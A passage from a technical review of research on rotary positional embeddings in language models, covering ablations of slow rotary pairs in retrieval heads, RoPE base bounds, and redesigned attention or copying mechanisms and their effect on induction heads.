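| 16 fastest | 1.00 |
| 16 random | 1.00 |
| 16 with the largest weight norms | 1.00 |
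| 16 with the smallest weight norms | 0.985 |
| 16 slowest | 0.885 |
| 16 slowest, in other heads from the same layers | 1.00 |

The loss from zeroing the slowest dimensions was modest but consistent, averaging 0.115 over three seeds. It grew quickly as Bayram zeroed more of them:

| Dimensions zeroed | Recall, slowest | Recall, random |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
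| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

The steep fall between 16 and 32 zeroed dimensions suggests that slightly faster pairs can make up for most of the loss of the slowest eight. The row for 32 gives the clearest contrast with random deletion, because zeroing 64 dimensions removes half of each head and does serious damage even when the dimensions are chosen at random.

Redundancy among heads can hide the effect entirely. When Bayram zeroed the 16 slowest dimensions in one head at a time, OLMo-2's recall stayed at 1.00 for all 30 heads. Patching 30 heads at once was still too few for some models. The table gives the recall lost by zeroing the slowest dimensions, relative to zeroing the fastest:

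| Model | Share of detected heads patched | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.225 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0.69 |

When Bayram patched only 30 heads in Mistral, the result was near zero because the unpatched heads could still find the passphrase. Patching more heads showed that Mistral was not an exception.

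Qwen2.5-7B was more sensitive. Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in 30 heads reduced its recall to 0.31 on average, while doing the same in other heads from the same layers reduced it only to 0.92. Gemma-2-9B's heads have 256 dimensions, so Bayram zeroed 32 of them to keep the proportion the same. This reduced recall by 0.195 when applied to half of the detected heads and by 0.45 when applied to all of them. Zeroing them in other heads had no effect.

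The control failed in Mistral. Patching half of its detected heads reduced recall by only 0.14, but patching the control heads reduced it to zero, which suggests that the detector had missed important retrieval heads. When Bayram selected heads by a copy score instead, the same patch reduced recall to zero and the control left it at 1.00. In another run with the original detector, recall under the control was 0.585 instead of zero, so the sizes of these single-seed effects are unreliable. Bayram therefore claims only that the effect has the same direction in all five models.

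Bayram also checked whether the patch damaged language modelling in general. Perplexity on plain text rose by 0.9% in OLMo-2 and by about 10% in Qwen2.5-7B, so the effect is less specific to retrieval in Qwen. This check is fairly weak because it used the 16-dimension patch, which leaves most of OLMo-2's recall intact, and because perplexity can stay low in models that have lost long-distance retrieval.

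The evidence that copying depends more on slow pairs as distance grows is even weaker. With the same seed, Qwen's recall under the patch fell from 0.28 at 4,096 tokens to 0.22 at 8,192. But recall varied by about as much across the three seeds at 4,096 tokens, from 0.28 to 0.34.

### Why weight norm did not predict the damage

Bayram's norm for a dimension is the sum of the absolute weights that produce it in the query. It measures how large the head can make that dimension, but leaves out the keys and, in Qwen, the bias vectors. It also does not show whether the dimension helps the head attend to the right token at a distance.

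A pair's frequency is more informative than its norm because it determines whether the pair's contribution to a matching token's score keeps its sign as the distance changes. Suppose a pair with a frequency of 0.01 radians per token adds 3 to the score at offset 0, its maximum, and a pair that barely turns adds 1, also its maximum. The faster pair adds 1.2 at an offset of 2,000 tokens but subtracts 3.0 at 2,200. The slow pair adds about 1 at both distances, so it can be more useful for retrieval despite its smaller norm.

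The comparison between norm and frequency is not quite fair to norm. The two dimensions in a pair share a frequency, so zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions removes eight whole pairs. Ranking individual dimensions by norm may select only one dimension of a pair, and the other can still carry part of the match. Ranking whole pairs by the combined size of their queries and keys would be fairer.

Norms also did not consistently distinguish retrieval heads from other heads. Retrieval heads' query norms were larger than those of other heads in OLMo-2, smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, and not significantly different in Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 use the same RoPE base, so the base cannot explain why their results differ.

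### What raising the RoPE base does

Raising the base gives a head more pairs that can match content over a long text. A head of width 128 has 64 pairs. Over 32,768 tokens, none of them stays within a quarter turn at base 10,000, while 15 do at base 500,000 and 17 at base 1,000,000.

A larger base can also prevent unfamiliar angles by slowing the rotation. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) calculate in *CoPE* that the 29 slowest pairs in Llama-3-8B never complete a turn within its original training length of 8,192 tokens. Without this slowing, longer texts would rotate these pairs to angles that training never covered.

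Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, argue that avoiding unfamiliar angles is not enough. They compare a key that resembles the query with a random key. If all dimensions are independent and vary equally, the expected advantage of the similar key at offset Δ is proportional to

B(Δ) = Σₘ cos(gₘΔ).

When B(Δ) is negative, the random key scores higher on average. Men and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest base that keeps B(Δ) from going negative anywhere in the context:

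| Context length | Smallest base |
|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27,000 |
| 8,000 | 84,000 |
| 32,000 | 640,000 |
| 128,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 million | 510 million |

They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on texts of 32,000 tokens with different bases. Perplexity hardly varied, but the model became much worse at looking up a line in a long list when the base was below roughly the predicted value. With a base of 500, perplexity stayed low even at 128,000 tokens, although the model could not retrieve information from texts as short as 1,000 tokens. They also trained a two-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of 100 and a context of 4,096 tokens, and it could retrieve information from only about the last 500 tokens.

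These experiments are much better evidence about the base than Bayram's head counts, which come from models that differ in more than their base. OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 share a base, yet their counts differ by more than those of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, whose bases differ by a factor of 100. Head counts also do not measure how far back the heads can retrieve. Isolating the effect of the base on these heads would require training models that differ only in their base, then measuring both head counts and recall.

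The bounds are approximate, because Men and colleagues assume that all rotary pairs contribute equally, whereas trained retrieval heads rely mostly on slow ones. Information can also pass through several layers, which may extend the usable context. Llama-2's base of 10,000 is below the bound for its context of 4,096 tokens.

Later theory supports the benefit of a larger base but also identifies a drawback. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising the base helps a head distinguish tokens but makes it harder to distinguish positions. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, 2026) similarly reports that a larger base improves interpolation but weakens extrapolation. The best value can also depend on the task. In tests of generalisation to longer sequences, *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* finds cases where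 bases both above and below 10,000 do better than 10,000.

Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, derives a much weaker lower bound on the base, requiring only that the slowest pair not complete a turn within the context. For 32,768 tokens, this bound is about 5,200. Meeting it is not enough for retrieval, since Men and colleagues found that a base of 10,000 left the effective context well below 32,000 tokens even after fine-tuning at that length. Liu also derives an upper bound, at which the slowest pair's rotation between neighbouring positions becomes too small for the computer's number format. The pair would then behave as if it did not rotate, which would erase its positional information but not harm content matching.

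### Content, coarse position or both

The angles in the main experiment make it unlikely that the slow dimensions encode long-range position, as Bayram interprets them. Over the roughly 2,000 tokens between the passphrase and the question, OLMo-2's eight slowest pairs each rotate by at most about 1.2 degrees, and Qwen2.5-7B's by at most 0.7 degrees. Such small rotations barely distinguish the passphrase from tokens elsewhere in the text, so zeroing these pairs mainly removed a comparison of content.

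*Full Attention Strikes Back* provides more evidence that retrieval heads rely on content. Its argument concerns slow pairs, but its token selector does not use them directly. For each retrieval head, the selector learns to compress the 128-dimensional queries and keys to 16 dimensions before rotation, so that the compressed scores match the head's full attention. The selector therefore has no rotary information about distance, yet it recovers over 90% of the tokens the heads need, according to the paper.

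For one head with a 32,000-token input, the 16-dimensional selector had to select 13,771 tokens to cover 90% of the attention, compared with 25,256 for a four-dimensional selector and 15,526 for a 32-dimensional one, so 16 dimensions were enough for this head. The model then attends to the selected tokens with its full, rotated queries and keys, so position still affects how much attention each one gets. After further training, a model using this method in its retrieval heads and short attention windows elsewhere scored 85.5 on a long-context benchmark at 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 for full attention.

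Other results suggest that position also matters. In *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found heads in Llama-2-7B where the pairs contributing most to attention depend on token distance. Removing these heads harmed answers about long texts more than removing random heads did. But when they removed the rotation, the relation between distance and dominant pair hardly changed within the model's training length, so rotation did not produce most of that relation. Removing whole heads also does not show which frequencies those heads need.

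The useful frequency also depends on the task. *AdaRoPE* trained a small retrieval model with four rotary pairs on a task with a 512-token context and a 32-token target window. With standard frequencies, the model relied mainly on its second-fastest pair. When it could learn its frequencies, it used all the dimensions and became more accurate. A task that restricts how far back to look requires positional information that a pair that barely rotates cannot provide.

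Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, report that reasoning tasks are mainly vulnerable to unstable content preferences, whereas retrieval tasks with several keys are mainly vulnerable to poor discrimination between neighbouring positions. They scored 49 task settings using the queries and keys of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and classified each task by how it ranked against the others. The result is compatible with content matching on slow pairs. Finding the right line in a list requires matching its label, but returning the value beside it also requires precise local order, which faster pairs can represent.

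*CoPE* gives some evidence that models can work without rotating their slowest pairs. It gradually reduces these frequencies towards zero, which removes positional information but keeps the pairs available for content. After training at 64,000 tokens, this raised the question-answering score at that length from 7.7 to 15.1. The experiment does not show that the original heads ignored coarse position, because the models trained with the changed frequencies and could have learned a different way to retrieve.

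Zeroing a pair removes its content and its rotation together. Separating them would require two changes to the slow pairs of the same trained retrieval heads:

- **Remove position.** Keep every query and key as it is, but apply the rotation for one fixed offset to all tokens.
- **Remove content.** Replace the queries and keys of ordinary tokens with their averages, and rotate them as usual.

Some slow pairs also make heads attend to the start-of-text token by default, so the second change should leave that token's key unchanged. Otherwise, a loss of recall might come from disrupting this default rather than from removing the match with the passphrase.

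The test should include long distances, because fixing the rotation changes almost nothing when the pairs have barely turned. At base 500,000, the fastest of the eight slowest pairs turns about one radian over 100,000 tokens. The test should also use two tasks. The first has a single passphrase, and the second has several identically labelled passphrases and asks for the earliest or latest. If slow pairs carry only content, fixing their rotation should not harm either task. If they carry both content and position, fixing the rotation should mainly harm the choice between passphrases, while averaging the content should harm both tasks.

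## Models with a redesigned position or copying mechanism

Deleting heads or frequencies from a trained model shows what that model depends on. Changing the architecture before training can show whether a model still learns heads for a step that its design already performs. To find out, researchers need to measure the heads as well as the loss, because a new design can lower the loss for reasons unrelated to induction. Few studies of new designs have measured the heads.

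### Keys that include the previous token

In the smeared-key experiment of 2022, Olsson and colleagues gave each head one trainable number that sets a weight w between 0 and 1. The head then replaces its key at position j with

w·kⱼ + (1 − w)·kⱼ₋₁.

In the running example, the key at "Dursley" now contains some of the key for "Mr", so the query from the second "Mr" can match it without a previous-token head. But the blend has to give more weight to the previous token. Suppose an exact match scores 10 before blending. If w is 0.5, the earlier "Mr" and the "Dursley" after it both score 5, so the head attends to them equally. If w is 0.2, they score 2 and 8, and "Dursley" gets about 400 times as much attention as "Mr".

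With the change, one-layer models suddenly improved at using context, so a single layer normally lacks access to the previous token in its keys. Two-layer models improved earlier than usual, but this does not show that they stopped forming previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues tested the change only in one- and two-layer models without rotary embeddings.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the idea to values and tested it in models with Llama's architecture. Each set of keys and values has four trainable weights, two for blending the current and previous keys and two for the values. On random sequences with repeated tokens, one layer of this design learned induction perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. An ordinary one-layer model struggled, and deepening the ordinary model to four layers did not speed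 up learning. The new design gave no advantage on a task that required memorising which token follows a given pair, so its advantage on induction was not just faster learning in general.

The larger models give a less tidy picture. Xu and colleagues examined the 128 sets of keys and values in a model with 2.9 billion parameters and counted which token had the larger weight:

| | Current token's key | Previous token's key |
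|---|---|---|
| Current token's value | 50 | 17 |
| Previous token's value | 9 | 52 |

Induction in a single head needs the previous token's key and the current token's value, a combination found in 17 sets. With the random starting weights, each combination would have had about 32 sets, so training moved sets away from this one. Most ended up taking the key and value from the same token, as in ordinary attention. The 17 sets could still be enough for induction, but the weights alone do not show whether their heads match content.

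This model's average benchmark score was 38.6, compared with 36.5 for an ordinary model trained on the same 500 billion tokens. At 19 billion parameters, the averages were 38.8 and 38.1, respectively. These are single runs on private data, although the design had a lower training loss in all five paired runs at 1.5 billion parameters. The scores show that shifting helps, but they don't establish whether induction is the reason.

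*New WR 128.8s* (ClassicLarry, 2025) describes a simpler version that replaces keys instead of blending them. The model is a small one from a public contest to reach a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Half of each head's dimensions do not rotate, and on these the method replaces each key with the previous token's key. A query can then match a position by the token there, using the rotating half, or by the token before it, using the other half. In the ordinary circuit, the identities of the two tokens can likewise occupy separate subspaces. Because the shifted dimensions do not rotate, a match on them is equally strong at every distance.

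Shifting only these dimensions worked better than shifting all of them. Together with four smaller changes, it cut training time from 131.2 to 128.9 seconds, mostly by allowing fewer training steps. The design was meant to allow induction in one layer, but the contest measures only speed and did not test whether this happens.

*Multi-Token Attention* (2025) mixes attention scores instead of keys, using a small trainable filter over neighbouring queries and keys. In principle, a filter that moves every score one position later would turn a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token into an induction head. The score for the earlier "Mr" would move to "Dursley", so the head would not need a previous-token mark.

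### Leaving some pairs unrotated

To test p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the rotary pairs, Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, with a context of 8,000 tokens, and compared their perplexity on two datasets (lower is better):

| Rotation | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| All pairs, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
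| All pairs, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| Fastest 75% of pairs | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest 25% of pairs | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| Slowest 75% of pairs | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of pairs unrotated lowered perplexity by 0.5% on Wiki and made almost no difference on FlanV2. Rotating those pairs was therefore unnecessary for these models, which fits the view that slow pairs mainly carry content. But perplexity does not show whether induction heads shifted their matching to the unrotated pairs.

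The last two rows suggest that models use the middle and slow frequencies for purposes other than the two-head circuit. A model that rotates only the fastest quarter of its pairs did worse than ordinary RoPE, even though its fast pairs can find the previous token and its unrotated pairs can match content, which is all that the circuit needs.

The model without the fastest quarter of its rotary frequencies did almost as well as ordinary RoPE, even though previous-token heads in trained models rely on those frequencies. At base 10,000, its fastest remaining pair turns only about 0.1 radians per token. If that pair's contribution to the attention score peaks at offset 1, it is only 0.5% lower at offset 0, compared with 46% lower for the fastest pair in ordinary RoPE. The model may have compensated with query and key vectors of much greater magnitude, or found neighbouring tokens in another way,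 as Li's small models did when a penalty removed the usual solution. Measuring its previous-token scores would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Learning the frequencies

*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes the frequencies trainable instead of choosing which pairs to stop rotating. All heads and layers share one set of 32 frequencies, which start at the usual RoPE values. In models from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, the fast frequencies stayed close to those values while the slowest fell towards zero, so training produced a result similar to p-RoPE.

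One slow pair instead lowered the scores of distant tokens almost regardless of content, much like the rotary offset features that Jonasson described. Its wavelength was about 2.2 times the training length, so it made slightly less than half a turn over the context. This is close to the half turn that Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie derived for the greatest positional contrast. A few slow pairs can therefore be useful for position even when most are better left unrotated.

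At 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary RoPE would need 3.4% more computation to reach the same loss as the model with learned frequencies. That model also retrieved a value more accurately from texts with up to 31 distracting keys. These texts all fit within the training length of 2,048 tokens. The frequency analysis averages over heads, so it does not show which heads used the new frequencies to retrieve the value.

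*AdaRoPE* gives each head its own frequencies and a trainable factor that sharpens its attention as the text gets longer. The paper motivates the separate frequencies with a synthetic task in which a one-head model has to decide whether a marked token lies inside a window at a chosen distance. The trained head relied on one particular band of high frequencies when the window was one token wide, and on progressively lower frequencies for windows of 32, 128 and 512 tokens.

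A one-token window requires a head to separate one offset from its neighbours, as attending to the previous token does. The task therefore supports the idea that previous-token heads need fast pairs and heads with a wider range need slower ones. In *AdaRoPE*'s language models, the learned frequencies also became slower on average in deeper layers. This matches the order of the circuit, in which previous-token heads come before induction heads, but the average covers every head in a layer, including those unrelated to induction.

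In four model designs with up to 2.7 billion parameters, *AdaRoPE* raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.91 percentage points over RoPE. Tests on a 430-million-parameter Llama model show how much each part contributed:

| Version | Training loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 2.692 |
| Shared learned frequencies, with sharpening | 2.685 |
| Separate learned frequencies, without sharpening | 2.683 |
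| Separate learned frequencies, with sharpening | 2.663 |

Most of the gain required both separate frequencies and sharpening. Karypis and colleagues, who did not use sharpening, found that shared frequencies consistently worked best. So even if different heads need different frequencies, whether separate frequencies help may depend on the rest of the design.

Using separate frequencies for different heads is more clearly useful when developers extend a trained model to longer texts. In a previous-token head, the key is ahead of the query by one token's rotation before RoPE is applied. Dividing every frequency by eight would not change that angle, but it would take eight tokens to cancel instead of one, so the head would attend most strongly to the token eight positions back. A head that matches content over long distances could benefit from the same change.

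After extending a 135-million-parameter model, *AdaRoPE* reset the learned frequencies of one head at a time. Most resets had almost no effect, and the head with the highest retrieval score was the most sensitive. Training had emphasised some of that head's medium and high frequencies, although retrieval depends heavily on slow pairs. Because the test reset all the head's frequencies together, it shows that their combination matters but not which ones the head uses to find a token.

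### Removing rotation from layers or whole models

Some models alternate layers that use RoPE with layers that use no position scheme. Bayram lists this design among several proposed remedies for RoPE's limits at long range. If the two-head account is right, previous-token heads should form mainly in the rotary layers of these models, and long-distance induction heads mainly in the other layers. Counting both kinds of head in each type of layer would test this.

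A more drastic option is to remove rotation after training. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* reports that a model recovers its ability to use context after a short period of further training at the original length, and then works on much longer texts. This recovery is hard to explain if the model depends on rotary previous-token heads, which lose their pattern without rotation. A first-layer head with no position scheme cannot rebuild that pattern, so deeper heads would have to take over, using order information from the causal mask. Tracking previous-token and induction scores during the further training would show whether they do or whether the model copies in a different way.

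Another design separates position from content within each head. In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek-V2 uses, the model computes keys and values for all heads from one compressed vector per token and applies the rotation to a few separate dimensions. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classified the 192 heads of a small model of this kind. Previous-token heads appeared in layers 1 to 5, and all five induction heads were in layer 12.

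The order fits the original circuit, so compressing the keys and values did not prevent either kind of head from forming. *Through the Bottleneck* suggests that sharing one compressed vector makes it efficient for induction heads to form in the same layer. This is only a hypothesis, because the paper's comparison is with the 2022 models, which differ in much more than compression. The scores were also measured on short children's stories rather than repeated random tokens, so they are weaker evidence of induction.

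### A separate head for copying

The clearest evidence that a model learns fewer heads for a step it no longer has to perform comes from Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. They add a copying head after the last layer, next to the usual output layer. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and turns the scores into probabilities for the tokens at those positions. The final prediction for a token v is

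p(v) = (1 − λ)·p_output(v) + λ·p_copy(v),

where the model chooses λ at each step. If no earlier token is worth copying, it can set λ close to zero.

At the second "Mr", the copying head should select "Dursley" at position 11. Its key for that position must still encode that the previous token was "Mr", so the design replaces the induction head but not the previous-token head. Models with this design would probably keep previous-token heads and have fewer induction heads.

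Godey and Artzi tested the second half of this prediction. They gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and counted the heads that put more than 30% of their attention on the correct token. When the sequence and its repeat totaled 128 tokens, the copying models had 4 such heads out of 768, and ordinary models had 13 to 15. The copying models with full attention in some or all of their layers predicted the repeat almost perfectly at every length tested. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model did worse than a uniform guess, with a loss of 13.8 nats against 10.8 for the guess.

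HAPAX training also reduced the number of induction heads, but the model lost much of its ability to copy. In Godey and Artzi's model, copying improved, which suggests that the new head took over the copying. Some induction heads remained, perhaps because other parts of the model use the information they add before it reaches the output. Godey and Artzi did not count previous-token heads, so the first half of the prediction remains untested.

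The copying head applies no rotation to its queries and keys, so distance does not directly weaken its matches. This matters most in a model whose ordinary heads can attend only to the last 256 tokens. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, after training on 4,096:

| Attention in the ordinary heads | Without copying head | With copying head |
|---|---|---|
| Last 256 tokens only | 14.3% | 99.4% |
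| One full-attention layer in four | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| Full attention in every layer | 49.7% | 54.8% |

The first row shows that rotary attention over short distances can prepare keys that an unrotated head then matches from very far away. The proposed rotary circuit divides these two steps in the same way. The full-attention models failed from 16,000 tokens onward with or without the copying head, probably because their ordinary layers no longer produced usable keys and queries. The short-range model also did poorly on harder tests with many similar keys, so its success at finding one isolated number overstates how well it retrieves in general.

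Better copying explains only part of the improvement in overall performance. The copying head also gives the training signal a second route into the model, bypassing the output layer, where most of the signal is lost. When Godey and Artzi blocked this route in a 135-million-parameter model but kept the copying head, only about a quarter of the improvement in loss remained. Models that read single bytes avoid this signal loss because their vocabulary is small, and they did not improve at all, although byte sequences contain plenty to copy.

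The lower loss is therefore weak evidence that induction heads limit the performance of ordinary models. Counting induction heads in the model with the blocked route would help explain why their number falls. If the number falls there too, having another way to copy is enough to make induction heads less useful. If it does not, the change probably depends on how the extra training signal shapes the earlier layers.
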